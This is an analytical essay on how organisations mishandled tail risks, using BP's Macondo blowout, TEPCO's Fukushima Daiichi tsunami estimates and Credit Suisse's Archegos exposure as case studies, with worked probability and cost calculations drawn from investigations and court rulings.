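BP drilled the Macondo well with the Deepwater Horizon, a rig hired from Transocean, which also employed the crew. Halliburton supplied the cement. BP's rules also covered hired rigs, but the company was slow to apply the rules to them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2009 | BP and Transocean amend the rig contract, adding provisions from BP's old safety system |
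| December 2009 | BP's date for completing the OMS rollout in the Gulf |
| January 2010 | BP completes Macondo's risk register with a tool that predates Texas City |
| 14–15 April 2010 | BP trains its Gulf well supervisors in its 2008 drilling standard |
| 20 April 2010 | Blowout |
| June 2010 | Gulf risk practices due to match BP's 2008 company standard |
| September 2010 | Process safety conditions due to take effect in the rig contract |

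A five-page "bridging document" was supposed to reconcile the two companies' safety systems. Its central table covered six subjects, including protective equipment, travel and diving, but none dealt specifically with preventing a major accident.

In January 2010 BP ranked loss of well control as one of its two highest major accident risks in Gulf drilling and placed the Deepwater Horizon in the high-risk category. But it carried out the resulting plans only on rigs it owned, and its only drilling rig in the Gulf was Thunder Horse, so the process left out most of the risk BP had identified.

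The well's own register was very different. The old tool defined a risk as an uncertain event that could affect "the delivery of well objectives". It had categories for safety and the environment, but the Macondo team rated well control only on cost, as a medium impact of $1–3 million. According to the Chemical Safety Board, the team was thinking of losing the hole, perhaps because a pipe got stuck, and not of a blowout. BP's rules required action on a medium risk only "where cost beneficial", so the team accepted the risk and planned nothing further. The disaster eventually cost BP about $65 billion, more than 20,000 times the top of the team's estimate.

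A draft internal review had warned that same month that drilling teams' registers often omitted major accidents. Nobody went back to revise Macondo's.

BP's own ranking gave it a good reason to start with hired rigs in deep water, even though a company that large cannot introduce a new system everywhere at once. It is harder to say whether an earlier rollout would have prevented the blowout. A joint study with Transocean might have brought to light a 2009 Transocean report that called gas reaching the riser, the pipe between the seabed and the rig, "the biggest concern". The report recommended treating every sign of inflow as real and closing the well quickly, which would have been enough to prevent the blowout on 20 April if the crew had done it.

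### How a well stays under control

Oil and gas deep underground are under great pressure. While drilling, the crew fills the well with a heavy fluid called mud, whose weight holds them back. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well, an event called a kick. If it is too heavy, it cracks the rock and leaks away. The pressure at the bottom of a column of fluid, in pounds per square inch (psi), is

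pressure = 0.052 × density (pounds per gallon) × depth (feet)

In round figures close to Macondo's, mud of 14 pounds per gallon exerts about 13,100 psi at 18,000 feet. The reservoir pressure is about 11,900 psi, so the mud contains it with a margin of 1,200 psi.

Once drilling is finished, the crew lowers a steel pipe called casing into the hole and pumps cement down through it to fill the bottom of the casing and the gap between the casing and the rock. The crew can then replace some of the mud with seawater and leave the well for another rig to bring into production. Seawater is lighter than the mud, at about 8.6 pounds per gallon, so replacing the top 8,300 feet of mud lowers the pressure at the bottom by about 2,300 psi. The reservoir's pressure is then 1,100 psi higher than that of the fluid above it, and the cement has to keep oil and gas from entering the well.

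The crew therefore needs to check the cement first. In a negative pressure test, they lower the pressure inside the well, close the well and watch for changes. If the cement is sound, nothing flows and the pressure stays at zero.

The last barrier is the blowout preventer, a stack of large valves on the seabed. Some close around the drill pipe, while the blind shear ram is meant to cut through the pipe and seal the whole well.

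### Centralisers and cement

By April 2010 the Macondo well was about six weeks late and $58 million over budget. The rock had already cracked once under the pressure of the drilling mud, so BP's engineers planned a delicate, low-volume cement job.

Centralisers are devices that hold the casing in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. Halliburton calculated with a computer model that the well needed 21, but BP had only six. BP flew 15 more to the rig, but its team thought they were the wrong type and used only the original six. BP's own investigation later concluded that the 15 were the right type.

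BP's decision to use six centralisers instead of 21 became one of the best-known of the disaster, and Halliburton cited it in its own defence. The choice may have mattered little. Simulations that Halliburton ran after the blowout showed little difference between the two numbers, and in 2013 the company pleaded guilty to destroying them. How BP made the decision is more troubling than the number it chose, because the team overrode a model's warning without working out what else it should change or check as a result.

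The evidence against the cement itself was stronger. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by the legal team of President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, found that some of Halliburton's own laboratory tests had shown the cement mixture to be unstable. Halliburton does not appear to have reviewed these results properly before it pumped the cement.

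On the morning of 20 April, BP sent home a team that had come to the rig to test the cement with acoustic instruments. BP's plan called for the test only if mud had leaked into the rock during cementing. The volume of mud returning to the surface suggested that it had not, but that volume does not show where the cement ended up.

Investigators still disagree about why the cement failed. The Chief Counsel's team thought the exact reason might never be known, and counted the poor cement mixture among the factors that raised the risk. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), agreed that the cement was unstable but ruled that this did not cause the blowout. It concluded that the bottom section of casing had broken while the crew tried to set a valve, and that the cement went through the break to the wrong place. BP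 disputed this account. Whichever explanation is right, the cement did not seal the well, and the next test could reveal that.

### The misread pressure test

BP changed its plan for leaving the well at least five times in a week without a formal risk assessment, according to a presentation by the U.S. Chemical Safety Board. The final version called for the crew to replace the mud with seawater before adding a second cement plug. It also included no instructions for carrying out or interpreting the negative pressure test, which federal rules did not require.

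The crew began the test late in the afternoon. They released the pressure in the drill pipe several times, and each time it rose again, finally to 1,400 psi, which is roughly what a leaking well would produce based on the round figures above. They then switched to the kill line, a narrow pipe alongside the riser, saw no flow from it for half an hour, and declared the test a success. But both pipes led into the same well and should have shown the same pressure. The Chemical Safety Board thinks a thick fluid left across the blowout preventer had probably plugged the kill line.

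Experienced members of Transocean's crew attributed the 1,400 psi reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud in the riser supposedly pressed down on the fluid below. BP's supervisors accepted this explanation, which the Chief Counsel's team later called "facially implausible". People who had just been told the cement job went well were looking for a reason the test might be wrong, and the Chemical Safety Board saw evidence of confirmation bias.

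The companies disagreed about whose mistake this was. BP's investigation said that its supervisors and the Transocean crew had reached the wrong conclusion together. Transocean replied that accepting the test was BP's decision. There was another chance to correct the mistake just before 9 p.m., when a BP supervisor on the rig discussed the readings by telephone with a BP engineer ashore. The engineer said, according to notes of BP's later interviews, that a properly arranged test could not show pressure on one pipe and none on the other, but neither man stopped the work.

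### The last hour

The crew started pumping seawater into the well at about 8 p.m. The court identified a first anomaly between 9:01 and 9:08, when pressure in the drill pipe rose although it should have been falling. A second anomaly had occurred by 9:14, while the pumps were off, and pressure spiked at 9:17. The crew noticed something odd by about 9:30 and stopped the pumps to investigate, but did not close the well. The first explosion came at 9:49.

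Crews normally detect a kick, an inflow of fluid into the well, by comparing the fluid going in with the fluid coming out. That evening the crew was also moving mud between tanks, which made the comparison unreliable. Transocean had not told them about a near miss in the North Sea a few months earlier, when another of its crews responded late to the same kind of inflow but the blowout preventer sealed the well.

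By the time the Deepwater Horizon's crew activated the blowout preventer, gas was already above it and rising. The crew sent the flow into a device designed to separate small amounts of gas from mud, and the flow overwhelmed it. Sending the flow overboard might have given them more time.

The blind shear ram should still have stopped the flow from below. An automatic system was designed to close it if the rig lost contact with the preventer, and the system had two control pods in case one failed. Investigators found a weak battery in one pod and a miswired valve in the other. The court found that poor maintenance had stopped the system from working, and that the ram would otherwise have sealed the well. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, however, concluded in *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) that the ram probably did close that night, but that pressure had buckled the drill pipe,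 so the blades punctured it without sealing the well. If so, the crew's earlier attempt to close the well may have contributed to the buckling by changing the pressures on the pipe.

### Barriers with a shared cause of failure

On paper, Macondo had several barriers between the reservoir and the rig. Suppose a well has three, each with a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

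0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Now suppose that some fraction *β* of each barrier's failures comes from a single cause that disables all three, such as a bad maintenance contractor. Each barrier still fails once in 100 times, so a test of any one of them would give the same result as before. But the chance that all three fail becomes

0.01*β* + (0.01 × (1 − *β*))³

| Share of failures from the common cause (*β*) | Chance that all three fail |
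|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |

If only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the system is a thousand times more likely to fail than one would estimate by multiplying the barriers' individual failure rates. Halving the rate of common-cause failures would halve the risk, while adding a fourth barrier exposed to the same cause would hardly reduce it.

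The two control pods were not independent, because the same company maintained both. The other barriers were linked by people's beliefs. Because the crew trusted the cement, they were more willing to explain away the pressure test, and once they had accepted the test, they had less reason to suspect that rising pressure meant a kick. The blowout preventer also depended on the crew noticing the kick before gas passed the preventer. The mistaken belief that the cement was sound therefore weakened every later barrier except the automatic system.

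### Seven years without a lost-time injury

On the day of the blowout, executives from BP and Transocean were visiting the Deepwater Horizon, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day of work.

That record was an achievement, but it was not evidence that the well was safe, because blowouts and everyday injuries have different causes. Even seven years without a blowout would be consistent with an annual blowout probability as high as 35% at the 95% confidence level, using the calculation behind the rule of three.

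After the Texas City explosion, BP had reason to know that injury rates don't measure process safety. Yet the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the performance plans of BP staff responsible for the rig contained no process safety measures. The Board's *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (2012) extends the criticism to trade associations and American regulators, who also judged offshore safety largely by injuries and deaths. After the disaster, Transocean described 2010 as its best year for safety, based on its injury rate and a measure of potential severity, and paid executives bonuses accordingly.

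Better indicators were available, and EHS Today's *Critical Lessons 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored* mentions two that the board's investigators suggested: timely checks of safety-critical equipment and the response to well control events. On 8 March 2010, six weeks before the blowout, the crew took 35 to 40 minutes to deal with a kick at Macondo. BP's drilling standard required an incident report, which would have led to an investigation, but BP did not file one. A supervisor later said he had not known of the requirement.

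### What BP and the regulator expected

In its 2009 exploration plan for the Macondo area, BP estimated that a worst-case blowout would release 162,000 barrels a day, well above the roughly 50,000 to 60,000 that escaped daily. But BP called a spill unlikely in that plan, and stated in its regional response plan that it could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. Federal scientists later estimated that skimming vessels collected about 3% of the oil. The worst-case estimate met a regulatory requirement but did not lead BP to prepare for a spill of that size.

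The regulator, the Interior Department's Minerals Management Service (MMS), exempted the well from a detailed environmental review, having already assessed drilling in the region as a whole. One of those assessments put the most likely size of a large spill at about 4,600 barrels. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana (2015) set the amount discharged from Macondo at 3.19 million barrels, about 700 times as much. The estimate may well have been correct for ordinary spills, but a most likely size gives almost no information about the tail.

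Blowouts were not especially rare. MMS engineers had counted 39 in American waters from 1992 to 2006, or one for every 387 wells, and cement problems had contributed to 18 of them. Most were small and unlikely to attract public attention. Confidence in the blowout preventer kept the estimated risk of a catastrophe low.

That confidence had little support. In June 2010, The New York Times described a 2009 study by the Norwegian firm Det Norske Veritas for Transocean. It found 11 cases in which crews on deepwater rigs had lost control of a well and used the preventer. The preventer failed in five of them. That is a failure rate of 45%, although with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 77%. Even 17% is far too high for a last line of defence. Preventers passed routine tests much more often, but those tests do not involve cutting a buckled pipe with oil rushing through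 it.

### Fault and motive

Each company put most of the blame elsewhere. BP's investigation described a chain of failures by several companies, Transocean blamed BP's well design and decisions, and Halliburton said it had followed BP's instructions. The court found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault, according to vLex's *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Legal Update*. It found Transocean and Halliburton negligent and assigned 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

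*Judge* (Breslow, 2014) reports that the ruling referred to BP's "profit-driven decisions". The commission's chief counsel, Fred Bartlit, had said in November 2010 that his team had found no case of someone consciously choosing money over safety. These statements can be reconciled, because an engineer who skips a test to save half a day may sincerely think the test unnecessary. The Chief Counsel's Report blames BP's management processes for not checking whether time-saving measures also raised the overall risk. Many such decisions on one well can each seem reasonable but together become dangerous.

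### Offshore safety rules in 2026

The Interior Department broke up MMS after the disaster because the agency had both collected revenue from drilling and policed drilling safety. Since 2011, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) has handled safety, and another bureau has handled leasing. New rules required companies to have a safety and environmental management system and to run negative pressure tests. A 2016 rule set stricter standards for well design, monitoring and blowout preventers.

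The government has since revised that rule with each change of administration. BSEE relaxed parts of it in 2019, tightened some again in 2023, and proposed further changes in February 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). Companies would have 120 days to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer, up from 90, and would no longer routinely send BSEE the qualifications of the outside experts who certify their equipment. These changes would loosen the rule only slightly. BSEE expects them to save the whole industry about $434,000 over ten years, which also suggests that the existing requirements were hardly a burden.

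The reorganisation of July 2026 was more significant. The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration* put leasing and safety back in one agency, but kept revenue collection separate and left existing safety rules in force. The department argued that companies' operational failures, not the structure of MMS, had caused the disaster. NRDC's *Interior Department Plans to Recombine Offshore Agencies Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster* objects that the commission had found a dangerous conflict of interest in that structure. The department is right about the immediate causes, but the rules did not require the test that the companies misread, and a regulator with divided aims is less likely to write demanding rules.

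Preparation for spills has changed less. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas*, a November 2026 report by Congress's audit agency, found that the rules for spill response plans still dated from 1997. A proposal to add lessons from Deepwater Horizon had stalled in the Interior Department as of May 2026. BSEE was also conducting fewer spill exercises and equipment checks than in 2019, and had met its target for the most valuable unannounced exercises only once in seven years.

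In August 2026 the Interior Department also proposed loosening its 2016 rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, including its requirements for monitoring blowout preventers.

### The four questions applied to BP

BP's Gulf drilling unit ranked blowouts among its two worst dangers in the same month that the Macondo team completed a risk register that left them out. UBS's units had similarly assigned different risks to the same securities.

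The estimates that affected decisions understated the risk. The well team used a figure of $1–3 million rather than the much larger worst case in the company's regulatory filing. BP and MMS also trusted a blowout preventer whose record in real emergencies was poor. Better evidence was available to the industry before April 2010, although Transocean had commissioned the most alarming study and BP may not have seen it.

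News of the March kick did not move up through BP's reporting system, and the people running the Deepwater Horizon did not hear about the company's concern over hired rigs. Contracts made these communication failures worse, because what Transocean knew about late responses to kicks stayed largely within Transocean.

On the last day, the people involved had enough authority to intervene. BP's supervisors could have repeated the pressure test, the engineer ashore could have insisted on it, and anyone on the rig had the right to stop the work. They had a reading of 1,400 psi and almost an hour after the telephone call to act on it, but because they believed the well was sealed, they kept removing the mud that was holding back its pressure.

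## TEPCO's tsunami estimates for Fukushima Daiichi

Unlike BP's well team, which left a blowout off its risk register, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had estimated their tail risk. In March 2008 they learned from a trial calculation that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level. On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of roughly that height over the site, flooding electrical equipment on the lower floors. Cooling failed, and three reactors melted down. More than 22,600 people were still living away from home in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

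### How engineers estimate a tsunami

When TEPCO ordered the first reactor in 1966, it planned for a water level of 3.122 metres, based on the 1960 earthquake in Chile. In 2002 it adopted a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, which gave an estimate of 5.4 to 5.7 metres, and the company raised some pumps, according to Nuclear Engineering International. By February 2009 newer tide and seabed data had brought the estimate to 6.1 metres, according to a Tokyo High Court judgment of June 2025 published by Courts of Japan.

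To make such an estimate, engineers first choose a source, meaning an earthquake with a given position, size and slip (how far the two sides of the fault move past each other). The slip determines how much seabed rises, and the rising seabed lifts the water above it. A computer model then follows the wave to the shore. In the open sea its speed depends on the depth:

speed = √(9.8 × depth)

A tsunami travels at about 200 metres a second in water 4,000 metres deep. In shallower water it slows down and grows, with its height roughly proportional to 1/depth^¼, so it is about 4.5 times higher at a depth of 10 metres than at 4,000 metres. Engineers add the tide, vary the details of the tsunami's source, and keep the highest result.

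The estimated tsunami height depends most on the choice of source. The engineering society's method included no source along the deep-sea trench off Fukushima because there was no record of a large tsunami starting there. For the 2008 calculation, TEPCO's consultants used the same method but moved the source of an 1896 tsunami south from the Sanriku coast to the trench off Fukushima. This raised the estimate from about 6 metres to 15.7 metres.

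### Why experts disagreed about the 2002 forecast

The reason for moving the source was a government forecast. In July 2002 the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion assessed the Japan Trench, where one tectonic plate slides under another. It looked at tsunami earthquakes, which cause much bigger waves than their shaking would suggest. The forecasters counted three in 400 years (1611, 1677 and 1896) and concluded that another could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. Three in 400 years is a rate of 0.0075 a year, so the chance of at least one in 30 years is

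1 − e^(−0.0075 × 30) ≈ 20%

For any particular 200-kilometre stretch they gave 6%, or roughly 1 in 500 a year.

Some seismologists questioned the count of three events, because the 1611 earthquake might have started off Hokkaido, or an undersea landslide might have caused its tsunami. Counting two events instead of three lowers the 30-year chance only modestly, from 20% to 14%.

The more important dispute was whether a tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima at all. The forecasters thought it could, mainly because the plate boundary has the same basic shape all along the trench. A 2003 paper pointed out that soft sediment is prominent only off Sanriku, and suggested that without it an earthquake of this type might not cause a large tsunami. Both ideas were hypotheses, and the forecasters later gave their estimates of location and probability a C on a scale from A to D. Disaster officials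 in the Cabinet Office would have preferred not to publish the forecast, and had a warning about its limits added to the preface.

The lack of any such earthquake on record off Fukushima was weak evidence against the forecast. If the annual chance of one is 1 in 500, a 400-year record has about a 45% chance of containing none (0.998⁴⁰⁰).

The engineering society surveyed specialists on this question. In 2004, six seismologists gave an average weight of 60% to the view that tsunami earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench. In 2008, eight seismologists gave that view 67.5%, but part of that was for a version with smaller earthquakes in the south. The version used to calculate the 15.7-metre figure got about 39%.

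A disagreement like this can go straight into the estimate:

annual probability = *w* × (probability if the forecast is right) + (1 − *w*) × (probability if it is wrong)

Here *w* is the weight on the forecast. Even if the second term is zero, cutting *w* from 100% to 39% divides the result by only about 2.6. TEPCO continued to design for about 6 metres, which in effect set *w* to zero.

TEPCO's consultants had done a calculation of this kind in 2004 and put the annual chance of a wave above 10 metres at slightly under 1 in 100,000. That is far below 1 in 500 because many earthquakes off Fukushima would send a smaller wave to the plant, and the 15.7-metre figure assumed an earthquake in the worst position. A second study gave slightly under 1 in 10,000, but TEPCO received it only after the disaster. The method was still experimental, and the tenfold difference between the two studies is a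 good reason not to rely on either figure.

### Putting off the decision

TEPCO could have calculated its 15.7-metre estimate much earlier. In August 2002 the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to calculate a tsunami height from the new forecast. A TEPCO engineer argued against doing so for about 40 minutes. NISA eventually accepted that the company would address the forecast through longer-term research on probabilities.

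The question arose again in 2006, when NISA ordered a review of existing plants under new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's civil engineers expected the reviewers to insist on using the forecast. On 10 June 2008 they spent more than an hour and a half presenting the calculation to Sakae Muto, deputy head of the nuclear division. To keep the wave out with a wall alone, TEPCO would have needed one 10 metres high on ground that was already 10 metres above sea level. Muto asked how reliable the figures were and what permits a breakwater would require.

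In mid-2008 Muto decided to ask the engineering society to study the matter and revise its method, which would take about three years. Until then TEPCO would use the old method for the review. This was a defensible way to settle a scientific question, and the academics TEPCO consulted accepted the plan. One thought the forecast's tsunami was too large to use in the review, while another warned that TEPCO would need positive evidence to ignore it. At Japan Atomic Power, which ran the Tokai No. 2 plant further south, someone at an internal meeting asked whether it was all right to put things off like this, but the company went along with the plan.

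TEPCO did not have to wait for the study to finish before protecting the plant. A paper by its own staff proposed taking whatever measures were possible before the new method was ready. But "Tepco did not take interim compensatory measures", according to a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that Business Standard quoted before the report was published.

Japan Atomic Power did take some protective measures. By September 2009 it had built an embankment at Tokai No. 2, partly to use up soil from other works, and fitted flood doors, shutters and barriers. The High Court noted that the buildings were still not properly watertight, and that the company had not acted out of a belief that a huge tsunami was coming. The case shows that a company could add protection without first deciding who was right about the forecast.

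TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami, at a meeting that lasted 30 or 40 minutes.

### What cheap protection was worth

Suppose watertight doors and a generator on high ground would have halved the chance that a wave above 10 metres caused a meltdown. Take the loss from a meltdown as ¥13.3 trillion, the amount the Tokyo District Court counted in 2022. The expected saving is

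annual probability × 0.5 × ¥13.3 trillion × years of use

| Annual probability of the wave | Expected saving over 3 years | Expected saving over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | ¥20 billion | ¥133 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | ¥2 billion | ¥13 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | ¥0.2 billion | ¥1.3 billion |

Suppose the work cost ¥1 billion, though the real cost could have been several times higher. The expected losses avoided during the three years of the study would exceed that cost at any annual probability above about 1 in 20,000. Over 20 years, they would exceed it even at 1 in 100,000, close to the lowest estimate TEPCO had. Modest spending was therefore probably worthwhile, and TEPCO could have seen this without settling the dispute about the forecast.

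Shutting down would have been far more expensive than the doors. The same calculation had also shown flooding at TEPCO's neighbouring plant, Fukushima Daini, so both plants would have had to close. Together they produced about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about 23% of demand in TEPCO's area. Replacing that with fossil fuel would have cost at least ¥6 more per kilowatt-hour, or about ¥400 billion a year. Counting only financial losses, a shutdown would have been worth that cost only if the annual chance of disaster was above 3%, which is 600 times the threshold for the doors.

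It is less certain that cheap measures would have worked. The shareholders who sued TEPCO's former executives argued that the company could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. They also argued that it could have put emergency power on higher ground, as Taipei Times (2025) reported. The High Court replied that the normal practice was to keep water off the site. It thought engineers faced with 5 metres of water above ground level would have planned seawalls first and would not have relied on watertight doors alone. The court is probably right about what engineers would have proposed as a permanent solution, but that doesn't show that doors were useless as a temporary one.

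Events at the plant partly support both sides. One air-cooled generator at reactor 6 survived and kept reactors 5 and 6 under control. Generators serving reactors 2 and 4 also stayed dry, but the switchboards they fed were flooded. A generator on a hill would therefore have helped only if there had been dry equipment to connect it to.

A seawall designed from the 2008 calculation might have been too low in front of reactors 1 to 4 in 2011. The calculation showed the highest water at the southern edge of the site and only 9.3 metres directly in front of those reactors, and the 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one it assumed. Placing backup power on high ground would not have required predicting where the water would come in.

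### What Onagawa shows

The Onagawa plant, on the same coast, was closer to the epicentre, but its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it 14.8 metres above sea level. The earthquake lowered the site by about a metre and the tsunami reached about 13 metres, leaving the main site less than a metre above the water. All three reactors shut down safely.

The comparison shows that extra height could prevent this kind of disaster, and that a Japanese power company had found it affordable decades earlier. It is weaker evidence that Tohoku Electric managed tsunami risk better in the 2000s. Onagawa is on the Sanriku coast, which had severe tsunamis in 1896 and 1933, so its designers had reason to worry about tsunamis without relying on a disputed forecast. In 2008 Tohoku Electric was also reluctant to apply the forecast in full, and it supported TEPCO's plan to wait for more study. Onagawa could also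 have failed if the wave had been slightly larger.

TEPCO's managers knew about the difference. At a meeting in February 2009, Ichiro Takekuro, the head of the nuclear division, asked about Onagawa and Tokai, and a civil engineer answered that Onagawa had been on high ground from the start.

### Whether TEPCO could have foreseen the disaster

The Japanese parliament's investigation commission, NAIIC, concluded in 2012 that the accident "could and should have been foreseen and prevented". An independent review from International House of Japan (2026) quotes the commission's finding of a "distortion of risk management at TEPCO". The commission thought TEPCO had treated tsunami research mainly as a threat to its own operations, because the findings might force it to stop reactors or weaken its position in court. A company can easily make this mistake when it defines risk by its own objectives,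 as it does under ERM. The IAEA also criticised TEPCO and NISA for delaying their response.

Japanese courts have been more lenient towards the executives. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and Takekuro on charges of professional negligence. *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (前田, 2025) explains that the prosecution argued that TEPCO should have stopped the reactors until the protection was ready, not that it could have finished a seawall in time. The courts therefore asked whether the forecast was solid enough to require a shutdown, and found that it did not show a realistic possibility of a wave above 10 metres.

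In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ruled in a shareholders' suit that four former executives must pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. It found that they had put off decisions instead of taking the necessary measures, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The Tokyo High Court overturned the ruling in June 2025. It held that TEPCO should have respected the forecast but that the executives had no legal duty to act on it quickly. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*.

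These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because justifying a shutdown takes much stronger evidence than justifying watertight doors, and the investigators were not deciding whether to punish anyone. But the High Court held that if a tsunami was foreseeable enough to require protective works, running the plant during those works would be unacceptable. This reasoning leaves a gap, because a danger serious enough for some precautions but not for a shutdown then creates no duty at all, and most tail risks are of that kind. The court itself wrote that nuclear executives should face a stricter standard in future.

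Evacuees were still suing TEPCO in 2026. Japanese law makes nuclear operators pay for damage regardless of fault, so TEPCO can lose these cases without any finding that it should have foreseen the tsunami. *前回審査会（第 69回）以降に判決のあった訴訟について* (2026), a list from Japan's science ministry (MEXT), includes eight High Court rulings that became final in January. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026) reports that on 2 September the Osaka District Court ordered TEPCO to pay about ¥90 million to some of 221 evacuees, but cleared the government because regulation would hardly have prevented the accident. Courts have followed that reasoning since 2022, when the Supreme Court ruled for the government by three votes to one, according to JAIF, a nuclear industry association. TEPCO lost again at the Sendai High Court on 16 October.

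### The four questions applied to TEPCO

By 2008 TEPCO's staff had identified the tsunami risk and had a specific scenario, a wave height and a list of possible defences, which is more than UBS, Boeing or the Macondo team had for the risks they faced.

TEPCO's estimate of the tsunami's height was good, but partly by luck, because the actual earthquake was much larger than the one the estimate assumed. TEPCO never settled on a probability for such a tsunami, and in practice it kept using the 6-metre figure.

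The result reached Muto and later Takekuro, who had authority over the plant. At the February 2009 meeting, with the chairman and president present, a manager mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked why. The board never discussed the calculation, according to *tepco knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), a blog post about a TEPCO press conference. TEPCO did not give NISA the figure for almost three years. In a separate opinion on the 2025 acquittals, Justice Kusano of the Supreme Court suggested that TEPCO's failure to report it promptly might have supported a different criminal charge.

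TEPCO's main failure was not acting on what it knew. Muto's plan set a rough date for a better estimate but included no protection for the years before then, when the plant would keep running with its emergency power equipment below the height of the calculated wave.

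## Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank after the post-2008 reforms

Regulators rewrote their rules and guidance after 2008, so the cases of Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank give some idea of whether the new frameworks worked better than the old ones. TEPCO's managers put off acting on a single alarming calculation, whereas Credit Suisse's managers received alarming figures about one client, Archegos Capital Management, almost every week from July 2020 until March 2021. Archegos defaulted that month and cost the bank about $5.5 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had breached its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017.

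### Effective challenge

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC jointly issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, usually called SR 11-7, which expanded the OCC's 2000 bulletin on model validation. It describes two sources of model risk. A model can be wrong, or people can misuse a sound model because they misunderstand its limits.

The main remedy is effective challenge, meaning "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. A critic has to understand the model, gain nothing from approving it, and have enough standing that others will act on the criticism. Boeing's authorised representatives, for example, understood the aircraft but depended on Boeing for their pay.

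SR 11-7 also dealt better with rare events than the 2000 bulletin had. The regulators warned that estimates of risk can become too optimistic in good times, as they did at UBS. They also said that if a bank lacks the data to test a model, its senior managers should know that when they use the results.

The guidance mainly covered whether a bank's numbers are sound. It was less helpful for dealing with managers who see a worrying number and do not act on it.

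### Lending through a swap

Archegos invested the personal fortune of Bill Hwang, a New York fund manager. After Archegos defaulted, Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss, which interviewed more than 80 people. Its findings are in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

Archegos made most of its bets with Credit Suisse through total return swaps, which let a client gain from a rise in a share price without buying the shares. In a swap on $100 of shares, the bank pays the client any rise in their price, and the client pays the bank interest and any fall in the price. The bank usually buys the shares itself, so that its gains and losses on them cancel out those on the swap.

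This works as long as the client pays. If the client defaults after the share price falls, the bank is left with shares worth less and nobody to cover the difference. The bank therefore takes a deposit at the start, called initial margin. The two sides also settle price changes as they occur, through payments called variation margin.

Credit Suisse's initial margin for Archegos was static, so it stayed the same in dollars even if the shares rose. Dynamic margin rises with the position's value. In the table, $100 of shares doubles to $200 and the bank pays the client the $100 gain. The client then defaults, and the shares fall by 20%, or $40, before the bank can sell them.

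| Margin terms | Margin held when the shares reach $200 | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5%, static | $7.50 | $32.50 |
| 7.5%, dynamic | $15 | $25 |
| 20%, static | $20 | $20 |
| 20%, dynamic | $40 | $0 |

Until 2019 Archegos posted margin of about 20% on its swaps. That year it asked for better terms, and Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5%. A reason for the cut was that Archegos was then using its swaps mostly to bet against shares, which offset the shares it held in another account at the bank. Credit Suisse also obtained the right to demand more margin, and Archegos agreed to pay extra on positions that would be hard to sell quickly.

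In 2020 Archegos switched to betting on rising prices in both accounts, so the offset disappeared. Credit Suisse kept the low rate and never charged the extra margin. By September the average margin on the swaps was 5.9%, compared with 15% in the other account.

### Limits that kept moving

Credit Suisse had two main limits on its potential losses if Archegos defaulted. The first applied to potential exposure, an estimate at the 95% confidence level that, like VaR, leaves out the worst outcomes. The second applied to the loss in a stress scenario, normally a 30% fall in share prices in developed markets and a 45% fall in emerging ones.

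| Date | Measured exposure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | $203 million (potential exposure) | $20 million | The business's risk unit is comfortable with the margin |
| July 2020 | $828 million (severe scenario) | $250 million | Staff discuss new margin rules but never introduce them |
| September 2020 | Nearly $500 million (milder scenario) | $250 million | The bank now assumes a 20% fall in developed markets instead of 30% |
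| February 2021 | About $1.4 billion (severe scenario) | $500 million | The bank has doubled the limit, and obtains $500 million more margin |

Credit Suisse also moved the swaps from one British subsidiary to another with a higher limit, which Archegos immediately exceeded. When credit staff lowered Archegos's credit rating in early 2021, they recommended raising its potential exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the guideline for a fund with the new rating was $10 million.

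The argument for the milder scenario was that a shorter period of stress was appropriate because Archegos held shares in large companies and Credit Suisse could end the swaps on any day. This is sensible if a bank can sell quickly and intends to use its right to end the swaps. But Archegos's positions were already large compared with daily trading in some of the shares, and the staff dealing with Archegos did not want to upset it.

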